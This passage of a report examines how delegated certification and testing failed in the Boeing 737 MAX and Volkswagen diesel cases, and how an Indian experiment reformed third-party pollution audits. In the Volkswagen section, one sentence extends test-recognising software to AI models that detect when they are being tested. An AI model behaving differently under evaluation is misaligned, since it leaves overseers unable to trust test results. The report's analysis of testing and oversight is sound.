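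Taking the decision back from Boeing would have helped only if somebody at the FAA had also asked for a full account of MCAS. Boeing did not update the certification plans, or some of the safety documents, when it extended MCAS to low speeds. It scattered the description of MCAS across several files, many of them revisions of papers for the previous 737. The FAA received a summary of the hazard analysis without the detailed assumptions, and received it too late to influence the design. JATR concluded that a reader could not have learned from these documents which sensors MCAS used or how far it could move the stabiliser.

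The House committee's staff found signs that Boeing had reasons to play down MCAS. Minutes of a 2013 Boeing meeting warned that calling it a new function might lead to more certification work and more pilot training. Those at the meeting preferred to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system, and a Boeing employee who represented the FAA agreed. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training. An FAA engineer in the representative's place would have had no stake in the Southwest contract.

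Boeing also asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA group that set the training requirements agreed in 2016 without fully understanding the system. Most pilots who flew the MAX did not know that MCAS existed, although Boeing's safety assessment relied on them to stop it if it malfunctioned.

Members of Boeing's unit were poorly placed to raise concerns. JATR found that they had to try to settle a concern within the unit before going to the FAA's experts, and it reported signs of undue pressure. In a 2016 Boeing survey cited by the House committee, 39 per cent of the representatives who replied said they had perceived such pressure.

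### The crashes

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a replacement sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, and the captain countered this more than 20 times before handing over to the first officer, whose corrections were weaker. The plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) puts the crash 13 minutes after take-off.

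A different crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft the evening before. With help from a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit, they cut the electric power to the stabiliser and landed safely. Pilots could therefore recover from the failure, but a safety assessment cannot assume that a third pilot will be present.

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for handling a stabiliser that moved on its own, but let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In December an FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. By then both Boeing and the FAA knew of the danger, and the decision to keep the MAX flying relied on pilots now reacting correctly.

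On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 left Addis Ababa and one of its sensors began to give false readings. The crew cut the power to the stabiliser, as the instructions required. But the aircraft was flying so fast and was so far out of trim that they could not correct the trim by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. China grounded the MAX the next day and the European Union the day after that. The FAA followed on 13 March.

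### Whether delegation itself failed

JATR concluded that "the extent of delegation does not in itself compromise safety", provided the regulator is sufficiently engaged. It criticized the FAA for having too little knowledge of MCAS and too few experienced engineers to judge Boeing's work independently. It recommended reviewing staff numbers and giving Boeing's unit members direct access to FAA experts, but did not recommend abolishing the unit.

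In February 2021, the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General (DOT OIG) found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) reports that the process relied on the manufacturer to point out significant changes, and that Boeing had not pointed out MCAS. DOT OIG also found that the structure of Boeing's unit did not ensure that its members were independent enough. *FAA again under fire over MAX certification process* (Dowling, 2021) notes that the same engineer could work on a design and then approve it for the FAA.

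The House committee's staff were the harshest critics, blaming Boeing's faulty assumptions and lack of openness, as well as what *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) calls "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". One of the main causes they listed was "conflicted representation", meaning that people who were supposed to represent the FAA also worked for Boeing. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the committee, later called the approval of the MAX a "fundamental indictment" of the certification process, but Congress did not end delegation.

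All three inquiries found that the FAA had too little information, and none proposed that it make every finding itself. They differ over whether better supervision is enough when the person approving a design works for the company that profits from the approval. DOT OIG's evidence seems to show decisively that it is not. JATR's condition of adequate FAA engagement is hard to meet when 24 FAA engineers oversee 1,500 people, and an engineer who approves her own design is a poor check even if nobody puts pressure on her. But the faulty assumption about pilots' reaction time shows that independence would not have been enough either.

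Testing by the regulator can also lose its independence. Before the MAX returned to service in late 2020, the FAA ran simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. Investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee reported that Boeing had inappropriately influenced those tests. The FAA replied that a number of the report's allegations were unsubstantiated.

### The case for delegation

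The practical argument for delegation is the volume of work. In March 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate that doing all of it in-house would require about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. Much of the work is routine, such as checking whether a seat fitting meets a strength requirement that has not changed for years. If FAA engineers had to do all of these checks, they might have less time for systems like MCAS.

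Boeing's engineers also know the aircraft better than anyone else. JATR pointed out that most of the world's aviation authorities delegate for this reason. A committee of outside experts appointed by the Transportation Secretary concluded in January 2020 that delegation was effective and that the FAA should keep it. But expertise is a weaker reason to delegate when a function is new, because knowing an aircraft well does not make its designers good at questioning their own assumptions. The FAA also needs enough expertise of its own to tell which findings are routine.

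Defenders also cite the safety record. Over five years, according to JATR, there had been about one fatal airliner crash worldwide for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. In the United States, one airline passenger had died in an accident in more than ten years. The FAA delegated extensively throughout that period, so delegation is compatible with very safe flying.

The safety record is weaker evidence of how well delegation catches a particular bad design, because pilots, mechanics, air traffic controllers and decades of experience with older aircraft all contributed to it. The MAX had made roughly half a million flights and had two fatal crashes when regulators grounded it. That is about one fatal crash for every 250,000 flights, some ten times the world average. Two crashes are too few for a precise rate, but they show that an excellent average can hide a dangerous model for a year and a half.

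### The 2020 Act

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It keeps delegation but limits it where the MAX's certification had gone wrong. An applicant must now tell the FAA about any system, such as MCAS, that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew, and explain how it can fail. Except for routine tasks, the FAA may not delegate findings about a critical design feature until it has itself reviewed and validated the assumptions about how people will behave. This rule would have required the FAA to examine Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond to an MCAS malfunction within four seconds.

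The Act also requires the FAA to approve each new member of a unit like Boeing's and to assign advisers who can talk to its members directly, and it bars the company from interfering with the members' work. Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* reports that the FAA can now impose larger fines for undue pressure, and mentions a $1.21 million settlement with Boeing over two cases of alleged pressure or interference.

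The company still pays the people who make the findings. A member who refuses to sign has more protection than before, but she still depends for promotion on the company that wants her signature. The disclosure duty is also limited, because a company can disclose only the failures its engineers have recognised.

The FAA has been slow to change some of the older rules. In June 2026, more than five years after DOT OIG made 14 recommendations, two were still open. One was to revise the rule for changed products so that it deals properly with new technology in old designs.

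### The criminal cases

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had deliberately misled the FAA about changes to MCAS. The department agreed the same day to defer prosecution, and Boeing admitted responsibility for the acts in the charge. The terms included nearly $250 million in fines and a $500 million fund for relatives of the victims, according to The Texas Tribune (2023).

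Mark Forkner, who had been Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX, was the only person to stand trial. Prosecutors accused him of deceiving the FAA group that decided what training pilots needed. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the extension to low speeds either, and a jury acquitted him in March 2022. If his lawyers were right, the information was lost inside Boeing before it could reach the FAA, and prosecuting the person who dealt with the regulator was unlikely to address most of what had gone wrong.

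In May 2024 the Justice Department told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate anti-fraud programme. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the terms. A year later the department agreed not to prosecute Boeing for misleading the regulator if it paid or invested $1.1 billion. Fortune (2025) reported that Boeing will have no independent monitor and may choose its own compliance consultant, who will check whether it has reformed.

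O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025. He held that he had no authority to refuse, but wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability", as Insurance Journal (2026) reported. The victims' families appealed. The Fifth Circuit held in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) that prosecutors had not violated the families' rights and that it had no jurisdiction to review the merits of the dismissal. In May it declined to rehear the case. Payments from a $444.5 million fund were due to start in September, according to Ryan's *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin* (2026).

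### Boeing's powers in late 2026

Boeing kept its ODA throughout, and in May 2025 the FAA renewed it for three years. But the FAA took over issuing airworthiness certificates from Boeing for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. These certificates confirm that a finished aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly. MCAS was part of the approved design, so an inspector who compared a new MAX with that design would have found nothing wrong.

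The FAA returned the power to Boeing in stages. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA took turns, week by week, issuing certificates for some aircraft. The FAA reported that both made comparable findings over eight months. Since 20 July 2026, Boeing has again issued the certificates for all its 737 MAX and 787 aircraft.

Alternating weeks was a sensible test because both groups of inspectors saw aircraft from the same factories at about the same time. But Boeing knew which weeks its staff would inspect and that the FAA would compare the results, so its staff had strong reason to be careful. The comparison also could not reveal defects that both groups missed.

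Some defects are hard to see in a finished aircraft. In January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because Boeing's mechanics had removed it for repairs and put it back without the four bolts that should have held it. Later that year, in *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), the inspector general judged those processes ineffective. The FAA argues that returning the final check to Boeing frees FAA inspectors to look for problems earlier in production, which might have helped in this case.

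Undue pressure has not disappeared either. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for safety violations. According to the agency, a Boeing employee had pressed a member of the ODA unit to sign off a MAX so the company could meet its delivery schedule, although the member had correctly found that the aircraft did not comply. Ryan's *Boeing's $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed* (2026) reports that Boeing has paid the fine, which is tiny for a company of its size.

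For new designs, the FAA now does more of the critical work itself. On 3 August 2026 it approved the MAX 7, a smaller version, after what it called "almost a decade of extensive review". The FAA (2026) said that it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and human factors. It had also required changes to the flight-control software and the crew alerts. It approved the largest version, the MAX 10, on 20 October, according to OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026). Defenders of delegation can fairly point out that the delays were expensive for Boeing and its customers.

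Whether the FAA can keep this up depends on its staffing. Bloomberg Government's *FAA Inspector Shortage Threatens Air Safety, Watchdog Warns* (2026) quotes testimony from March that the agency did not have enough inspectors to complete all required inspections easily. In November the inspector general opened another audit, of how the FAA oversees aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers. Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026) notes that the office last audited supplier oversight in 2008.

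## Volkswagen's diesel software: a product that recognised the test

Software in the engine controller of Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised the official test and held pollution down only while the test lasted. The results were therefore misleading, even though the laboratories followed the official procedure and recorded them accurately. Boeing's simulator tests had a different flaw, because they left out the conditions that made an MCAS failure dangerous.

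An engine controller is a simple machine that reads sensors and adjusts valves and fuel injectors, and the standard concerned exhaust emissions, not driving or judgement. The case is relevant here because software that recognises a test and changes its behaviour could defeat tests of almost anything that software controls.

### Why a manufacturer would turn the controls down

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which damage health and help form ground-level ozone. Cockerill (2026) explains the three main ways to reduce them in *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and others*, a London High Court judgment on diesels from carmakers other than Volkswagen. An engine can recirculate some of its exhaust, which lowers the combustion temperature. A trap can store the nitrogen oxides until the engine burns extra fuel to clear it. A pump can inject a urea solution that helps turn the oxides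 into nitrogen and water.

Each method has drawbacks. Recirculation makes more soot, which can clog parts, and the trap uses fuel. The urea tank needs refilling, and manufacturers did not want owners to have to do this between services. A manufacturer therefore saves money and trouble by turning the controls down whenever nobody is measuring emissions. This is hard to detect by reading the software, because an engine controller has tens of thousands of adjustable settings.

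According to a US criminal complaint described by Automotive Fleet, a trade magazine, Volkswagen began designing a new diesel engine for the American market in 2006. Its engineers realised they could not meet the stricter emissions limits due in 2007, and began work on software that would detect the test.

### A test with a published timetable

In Europe, the manufacturer chose a national authority, and a technical service ran or witnessed the emissions test for that authority, often in the manufacturer's own laboratory and at the manufacturer's expense. In the United States, the manufacturer tested its own cars and sent the results to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which repeated some of the tests before issuing a certificate.

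In the European test, the car ran on rollers in a room at 20 to 30°C, after resting for at least six hours at about that temperature. A driver matched its speed to a line on a screen, accelerating to 15, 32 and 50 kilometres an hour at prescribed moments. The car was driven through this urban section four times, then through a faster section that peaked at 120. The test took 1,180 seconds and covered 11 kilometres. The American test followed an equally fixed schedule and took about 31 minutes.

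Fixing a test in this way helps two laboratories get the same result from the same car, as the American court required for the crash-test dummy in 1972. But a manufacturer can program a published timetable into the car. The EPA's notice of violation listed the signals that Volkswagen's software used: steering position, speed, how long the engine had been running, and air pressure. On rollers the wheels turn but the steering wheel hardly moves, and commuters don't drive 11 kilometres at exactly the prescribed speeds.

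In the European version that Cockerill describes, a car might start in test mode. Once its acceleration stopped matching the official test pattern, typically within seconds, the software switched to a road mode with less exhaust recirculation. The American cars had similar settings, called "dyno mode" and "street mode". Around 2012 some of these cars had hardware failures, and engineers suspected that too much driving in dyno mode was straining the exhaust system. The US charges reproduced by DieselNet allege that managers who heard this explanation encouraged further concealment. In 2014 the engineers changed the software so that cars started in street mode and switched to dyno mode only when they detected a test.

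Regulators call such software a defeat device. The EU defines this as any element of design that senses speed, temperature or another parameter in order to change how the emission controls work, and that makes them less effective in conditions a driver can reasonably expect. The EU bans defeat devices, with exceptions for protecting the engine from damage and ensuring safe operation, for starting the engine, and for conditions that the test substantially covers. American law has a similar ban.

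### Three cars on Californian roads

European researchers had already found that diesel cars driven on the road emitted four to seven times the legal limits. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research organisation, hired engineers at West Virginia University to find out whether cars built for the stricter American limits did better.

Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) tested three cars for *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*. They rented two and borrowed the third from a private owner, so no manufacturer had prepared the cars for the tests. They checked each car for fault codes, installed portable measuring equipment, and drove five routes in Los Angeles, San Diego, San Francisco and the hills nearby. They also drove one car nearly 4,000 kilometres between Los Angeles and Seattle.

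The limit was 0.07 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile, or about 0.04 grams per kilometre.

| | Vehicle A | Vehicle B | Vehicle C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control system | Trap | Urea injection | Urea injection |
| Road emissions, as a multiple of the limit | 15 to 35 | 5 to 20 | 1 or less, but about 10 in the hills |
| Emissions in the official laboratory test | 0.022 g/km | 0.016 g/km | Not tested |

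The laboratory belonged to the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's emissions regulator. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies Vehicles A and B as Volkswagens. Both passed in the laboratory with about half the permitted emissions. On one run through San Diego, Vehicle A emitted 1.24 grams per kilometre, about 56 times its laboratory figure. City driving is harder on an engine than the official test, but the engineers started the road runs with a warm engine, which should have lowered the figure.

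The laboratory results ruled out a simple breakdown, because the same cars' emission controls worked on the rollers. The roads were an unlikely cause, since Vehicle C met the limit on four of the five routes. A faulty meter was also unlikely, because the engineers had compared their portable equipment with laboratory instruments.

Thompson and colleagues confined their conclusions to three cars and did not accuse anyone of cheating. They suggested technical causes for some of the variation, such as the periodic burning-off of soot in the filter. Vehicle B even met the limit on flat stretches of motorway with cruise control on. The measurements revealed a problem but not its cause, and it took a regulator to get the explanation.

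According to the EPA's notice, Volkswagen spent the following year attributing the results to technical problems and unexpected driving conditions. It recalled cars in December 2014, but CARB retested them in the laboratory and on the road and found only a limited improvement. Volkswagen admitted what the software did only after CARB and the EPA made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an adequate explanation. As with Cruise's permits in California, the regulators' strongest leverage came from their control over an approval the company still needed.

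The EPA made the allegation public on 18 September 2015. According to the agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the cars' emissions in normal driving were up to 40 times the American standard. Associated Press' *VW pleads guilty in emissions scandal; six employees indicted* (2017) reports that about 11 million vehicles worldwide had the software. Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy, obstructing justice by destroying documents, and importing cars using false statements (Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*). By July 2026 the scandal had cost the company more than 32 billion euros in fines and compensation, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Bilprodusenter vant første runde i stor diesel-rettssak*.

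### What failed

The test was the clearest failure, and regulators had plenty of warning. In the early 1990s, truck manufacturers in the United States had used software that recognised the official test cycle. A European Parliament committee discussing new emission rules in the late 1990s observed: "Manufacturers will of course design their vehicles to meet the test cycle." In the 2007 regulation that set the emission limits for these cars, EU legislators asked the European Commission to consider portable measuring equipment, but on-road tests began only after the scandal.

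The standard was also weak in Europe. The numerical limits applied only in the laboratory test, as both sides accepted in the London case. Manufacturers also had to limit emissions effectively in normal use, but the law gave no figure for the road. If an inspector measured a car at ten times the limit on a motorway, that was a reason to investigate but did not in itself establish a violation.

Verification mostly meant comparing a car's laboratory emissions with the legal limit. European authorities did not require manufacturers to describe their emission-control strategies until May 2016. American law did require this, but Volkswagen left the software out of its disclosures. A disclosure requirement helps when a company is careless or unsure of the rules, but a company that intends to lie will also lie in its disclosures unless it fears a test that could expose it.

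Checks after sale could have provided a test the software did not recognise, but American inspectors put used cars back on the rollers, and European checks of cars in service repeated the same laboratory cycle. A Volkswagen could pass approval, a repeat test by the authority and a check years later because its software recognised the test each time, so the three checks together provided little more assurance than one.

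The United States had done better with trucks. It required road tests of heavy diesel engines in use, although manufacturers carry out these tests, according to EPA's *Manufacturer-Run In-Use Testing Program Data for Heavy-Duty Diesel Engines*. Thompson and colleagues noted that no such requirement existed for cars. Volkswagen is to blame for the deception, but regulators had already seen the trick in trucks, so the company's concealment does not fully excuse them.

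### The repairs

The EU introduced on-road tests in 2016 and made them compulsory for new models in September 2017. A driver takes the car, with measuring equipment attached to its exhaust, through town, countryside and motorway for 90 to 120 minutes. The rules fix roughly how much of the trip each takes up but not the speed at each second, and other traffic makes every trip different. At first, the rules allowed a new diesel model to emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, or 168 milligrams. The EU later cut the multiple to 1.43, or about 114 milligrams.

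These tests still have published boundaries, such as a range of temperatures, so a manufacturer can tune a car to pollute more outside them. The EU therefore also required manufacturers to describe every strategy that changes the emission controls and the conditions that trigger it. In 2017 guidance, the Commission told authorities to accept engine protection as a reason for such a strategy only with proof of sudden, catastrophic damage, rather than long-term wear.

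Regulation (EU) 2018/858, which has applied since September 2020, changed how authorities enforce the approval rules. Before then, only the authority that had approved a car could withdraw the approval, and it had reason to be lenient with a manufacturer that could go to another country's authority instead. Now any member state can act against a car that breaks the rules, wherever it was approved. The Commission can test cars itself, order recalls across the EU and fine a manufacturer up to 30,000 euros per vehicle. It also reviews how national authorities work.

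Member states must check cars already on the market, with at least one test for every 40,000 vehicles registered the year before. A fifth of these tests must concern emissions. For a country that registers two million vehicles a year, that makes

2,000,000 ÷ 40,000 = 50 tests, of which 10 for emissions.

Ten tests are few for a market with hundreds of models, though one test can be enough if inspectors choose the right car. In the United States, the EPA told manufacturers within days of the scandal that its own testing would include additional evaluations designed to find defeat devices (Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*).

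### Cleaner cars and unsettled law

Roadside measurements in European cities have generally found far lower emissions from diesel cars approved under the on-road test than from earlier ones. A roadside sensor shines a beam through the exhaust of passing traffic, which gives the driver no notice and the car's software no signal that a test is under way. The on-road test is not the only cause of the reduction, since the newer cars also have better equipment, but manufacturers had little reason to fit that equipment when passing a laboratory test was enough for approval.

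Older vehicles remain a problem, as does tampering after sale. In the United States, EPA (2021) estimated that owners or workshops had tampered with the emission controls on about 15 per cent of the diesel trucks originally certified with them. The excess pollution was equivalent to adding more than nine million untampered diesel pickups to the roads. No approval test could have prevented this, because the trucks were clean when the manufacturer sold them. *Real-world NOX emissions from diesel pickup trucks in the United States* (Meyer and Bernard, 2024) uses roadside sensing to study such vehicles on the road.

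Courts are still deciding who is responsible for the older cars. In May 2025, almost ten years after the scandal broke, a court in Braunschweig, Germany, convicted four former Volkswagen managers and engineers of fraud and sentenced two of them to prison. That August, the EU's Court of Justice held that a carmaker cannot escape liability for an unlawful defeat device merely because an authority had approved it. Similarly, in most American injury cases, a certification label alone does not protect a manufacturer from liability.

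Carmakers mostly won the largest recent case, in which about 1.6 million owners in England and Wales sued more than a dozen manufacturers over about 40 alleged defeat devices. Only around seven were alleged to recognise the test, as Volkswagen's had. Most of the others simply controlled emissions better in test conditions. For example, the air entering the engine never fell below 17°C in the European test, so a car that reduced exhaust gas recirculation at 16°C would pass with its emissions controls fully on, then pollute more for much of the year in northern Europe.

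In July 2026 Cockerill held that this is not enough to make something a defeat device. The software's purpose must be to make the controls work better when it senses the test. The court found prohibited devices in three of the 20 sample vehicles, one Mercedes and two Peugeot-Citroëns, according to Leigh Day (2026), a law firm for the claimants. The firm says that British law now differs significantly from that of much of Europe. The High Court's *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026) acknowledges that more of the devices would have been unlawful under a broader definition, including some from every lead manufacturer. In October the High Court refused the claimants permission to appeal (Claims Journal, *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers*, 2026).

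The engineers' purpose matters when assigning blame, but it is a poor basis for routine checks because the exhaust is just as harmful to breathe if they meant well. Purpose is also hard to prove. The experts' reports in the London case ran to more than 10,000 pages, and Cockerill found none of their methods for isolating a setting's effect on emissions entirely satisfactory. If emissions limits apply on the road, an inspector can check compliance without determining the engineers' purpose.

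### When a product can recognise its test

A test is evidence about ordinary use only if the product behaves the same way when it isn't being tested. If software can detect the test, repeating it does not help. Another thousand runs on the rollers would have produced very precise measurements of Volkswagen's test mode but no information about its road mode. A product does not need to be intelligent to behave differently under test, though the problem is harder with AI models that detect they are being tested.

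One remedy is to change a feature of the test that should make little difference to the result. After the scandal, German officials ran variants of the European cycle, including one with a warm engine, and found cars from every manufacturer they tested exceeding the limits. British officials found no other company using Volkswagen's trick, but many cars polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory. Manufacturers mostly replied that they were protecting engine parts. Varying the test exposed the higher emissions, but someone still had to decide whether that explanation justified them.

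Unannounced tests work best against a fault that every copy of a product shares. Testing two Volkswagens was enough to expose a problem in 11 million vehicles, because all of them had been programmed to cheat. Detecting tampering takes a larger sample, since only some vehicles are altered. If 15 per cent of trucks have altered controls, the chance that *n* randomly chosen trucks are all unaltered is 0.85ⁿ, which falls below 5 per cent at 19 trucks. For very rare failures, testing without notice hardly helps, because the tester still needs millions of miles of driving.

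Some tests are also hard to disguise. An inspector can rent a car and measure its exhaust on an ordinary street, but to test how a driverless car responds to a child, she has to use a dummy. Software might learn to recognise dummies, even if no engineer intended it to. Recordings from ordinary traffic can provide some of the missing evidence, as the bus cameras in Austin did.

Outside testers can investigate questions that the manufacturer would rather avoid, and they don't lose sales if the product fails. But even an independent laboratory will measure low emissions if it runs the official test cycle, because the software recognises that cycle. The West Virginia engineers found the problem because they were independent and also tested the cars on the road. They could do this without the manufacturer's help because anyone can rent a Volkswagen, but an outsider who wants to test an airliner's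 flight controls usually needs the manufacturer's cooperation. The road tests did not show why the cars polluted. Regulators learned that from Volkswagen's own account of its software, which they obtained by threatening to withhold approval.

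## The Gujarat auditor experiment: what changes when the tested firm does not pay

European carmakers paid the technical services that tested their diesels, and Boeing paid the engineers who approved its designs for the FAA. It is hard to tell from these cases how much the payment mattered, because nobody ran the same checks on the same products under a different arrangement. The economists Duflo, Greenstone and two colleagues (2013) did something close to this in the Indian state of Gujarat for *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They changed who chose and paid the pollution auditors at some factories, kept the existing system at others, and had engineers repeat the auditors' measurements.

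### Audits that cost less than the measurements

Gujarat's High Court created the audit system in 1996 because state inspections were failing to control pollution. Every year, factories that could pollute heavily had to hire a private audit firm. The auditors visited in three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the factory and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. A factory risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity if it filed no report, and closure or a fine if its report showed a violation.

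The court had foreseen some of the dangers. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But the factory still chose the auditor, so an audit firm with a reputation for leniency could expect more work.

Many auditors cannot have taken all the measurements they reported, because factories paid too little for a proper audit. Auditors and factories told the economists that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or $200 to $300. Factories in the ordinary system that disclosed a price had paid about 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, would have cost roughly 40,000. The board considered the reports useless for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality. Industry asked the High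 Court to abolish the audits because the board did not follow up on them.

### The design

The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. For 2009 and 2010, 233 of them, chosen at random, were under new rules, and the other 240 stayed in the ordinary system. Before the experiment, the two groups had similar equipment and records with the regulator, so the new rules are the likely cause of any large difference afterwards.

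Under the new rules, the economists randomly assigned an auditor to each factory, which had to accept the assignment. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit. Engineers from technical colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings at the same points, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks. Their colleges never audited this class of factory, so they had no clients there to keep. If the checks were independent, an auditor who invented readings at ten factories would have had about an 11 per cent chance (0.8¹⁰) of avoiding every check.

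In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average stayed the same:

½ × 52,500 + ¼ × 40,000 + ¼ × 35,000 = 45,000 rupees

Towards the end of that year, the engineers also repeated readings at factories in the ordinary system, without warning the auditors there. About six months after the last audits, surveyors measured pollution at factories in both groups.

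### Readings just under the limit

The legal limit for particles in chimney gases was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. In the ordinary system, 73 per cent of the auditors' readings fell between 112.5 and 150, just low enough to pass. The engineers found only 19 per cent in that range and 59 per cent above the limit, while the auditors had reported 7 per cent above it.

The engineers' readings did not bunch below the limit as the auditors' did. Both sets would have bunched there if factories had been doing just enough to pass, or if the regulator had set the limit at a level they already met. The engineers also found more very clean factories than the auditors had reported. It seems that many auditors wrote down a number that would not attract attention, even when the true reading would have made the client look better.

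All the factories knew their audit dates in advance, yet the gap between auditors and engineers mostly disappeared under the new rules. That makes another innocent explanation less likely, namely that factories ran their cleaning equipment harder on audit days, much as Volkswagen's cars cut their emissions in laboratory tests.

| | Ordinary system | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
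| Engineers' particle readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent but did not end them.

Some audit firms, 15 in the second year, worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's readings under the two systems and found that they were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at factories under the new rules. The improvement therefore did not depend on finding more honest auditors. Adjusting for the factories' true pollution makes the same-firm estimate less precise but does not change its direction.

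### Why only the dirtiest factories cleaned up

Factories under the new rules also polluted less. Average readings fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28 per cent according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The overall effect is partly due to a few extremely dirty factories in the ordinary system. Capping the highest 1 per cent of readings roughly halves the effect, though other measurements at those factories suggest the high readings were genuine.

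The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose, because almost all of the reduction came from the worst polluters. The board's penalties probably explain this. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10 per cent of cases where its inspectors found pollution less than 1.5 times the limit, compared with over 70 per cent where pollution was more than ten times the limit. A factory slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest audit and little reason to change.

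Better auditing also did not reach factories that avoided it. About three in ten factories in each group filed no report in a given year, sometimes because they disputed that the rules applied to them. The economists tentatively estimated that the new system cost about $1,300 more per factory and produced benefits worth $7,300, but those figures rest on uncertain estimates of the harm from pollution.

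### Separating the choice from the payment

All the changes applied at once to every factory under the new rules, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from ending factories' payments to auditors. Duflo and colleagues argue that each change depended on the others. Without repeat measurements, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the readings. If factories had still chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would have remained valuable despite the checks. Random assignment would have achieved little if the fee did not cover the work. They cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, in which higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

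Reported pollution under the new rules jumped when accuracy pay began, while reports in the ordinary system stayed flat. Auditors in the ordinary system also became more accurate after the engineers had rechecked one of their clients. The economists did not randomise either of these, so the evidence is weaker, but it suggests that removing the factory's money would not have been enough without checks on the auditors.

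A reform in Italy gives better evidence on whether it matters who chooses the auditor. Italian towns must have their budgets audited, and until 2012 the mayor's majority on the council picked the auditor. The national government then replaced this choice with a random draw, which took effect in each town when its auditor's term expired. National rules kept auditors' pay within a narrow range before and after the reform. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, compared towns that had switched with towns still waiting, and found that debt repayments rose by 9 per cent and budget surpluses by 8 per cent after the switch, mainly because towns collected property tax from people who had been avoiding it.

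The draw also reduced personal ties between auditors and towns. The share of auditors who lived in the town they audited fell from 31 per cent to less than 1 per cent, and the share who had the same surname as a local politician fell from 7 per cent to 1 per cent. Besides changing how auditors were chosen, the reform ended reappointment and brought thousands of newcomers into the pool. But finances also improved in larger towns, where auditors had to have previous municipal experience, so the newcomers cannot explain all of the improvement. Vannutelli measured the towns' finances, not the accuracy of the audits, and Italian auditors advise on budgets as well as checking them.

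The Italian results also show a drawback of choosing auditors by lot. Vannutelli found larger effects where the auditor had more expertise, and a random draw may replace someone who knows the town well with someone who doesn't. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. Audited bodies may also resist random selection. In 2019 Italy's large municipalities won back the right to choose the head of their audit committee.

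Random selection helps less for choosing which factories to visit. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports a companion experiment, run with an Indian regulator, that doubled the inspection rate at some plants by adding randomly chosen visits. Compliance rose only slightly. Duflo and colleagues estimated that inspections the regulator targeted itself cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, because the regulator concentrated on the plants it expected to be dirtiest. A car regulator might therefore choose a reviewer at random but let the reviewer decide which parts of the manufacturer's evidence to examine.

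### From an experiment to a rule

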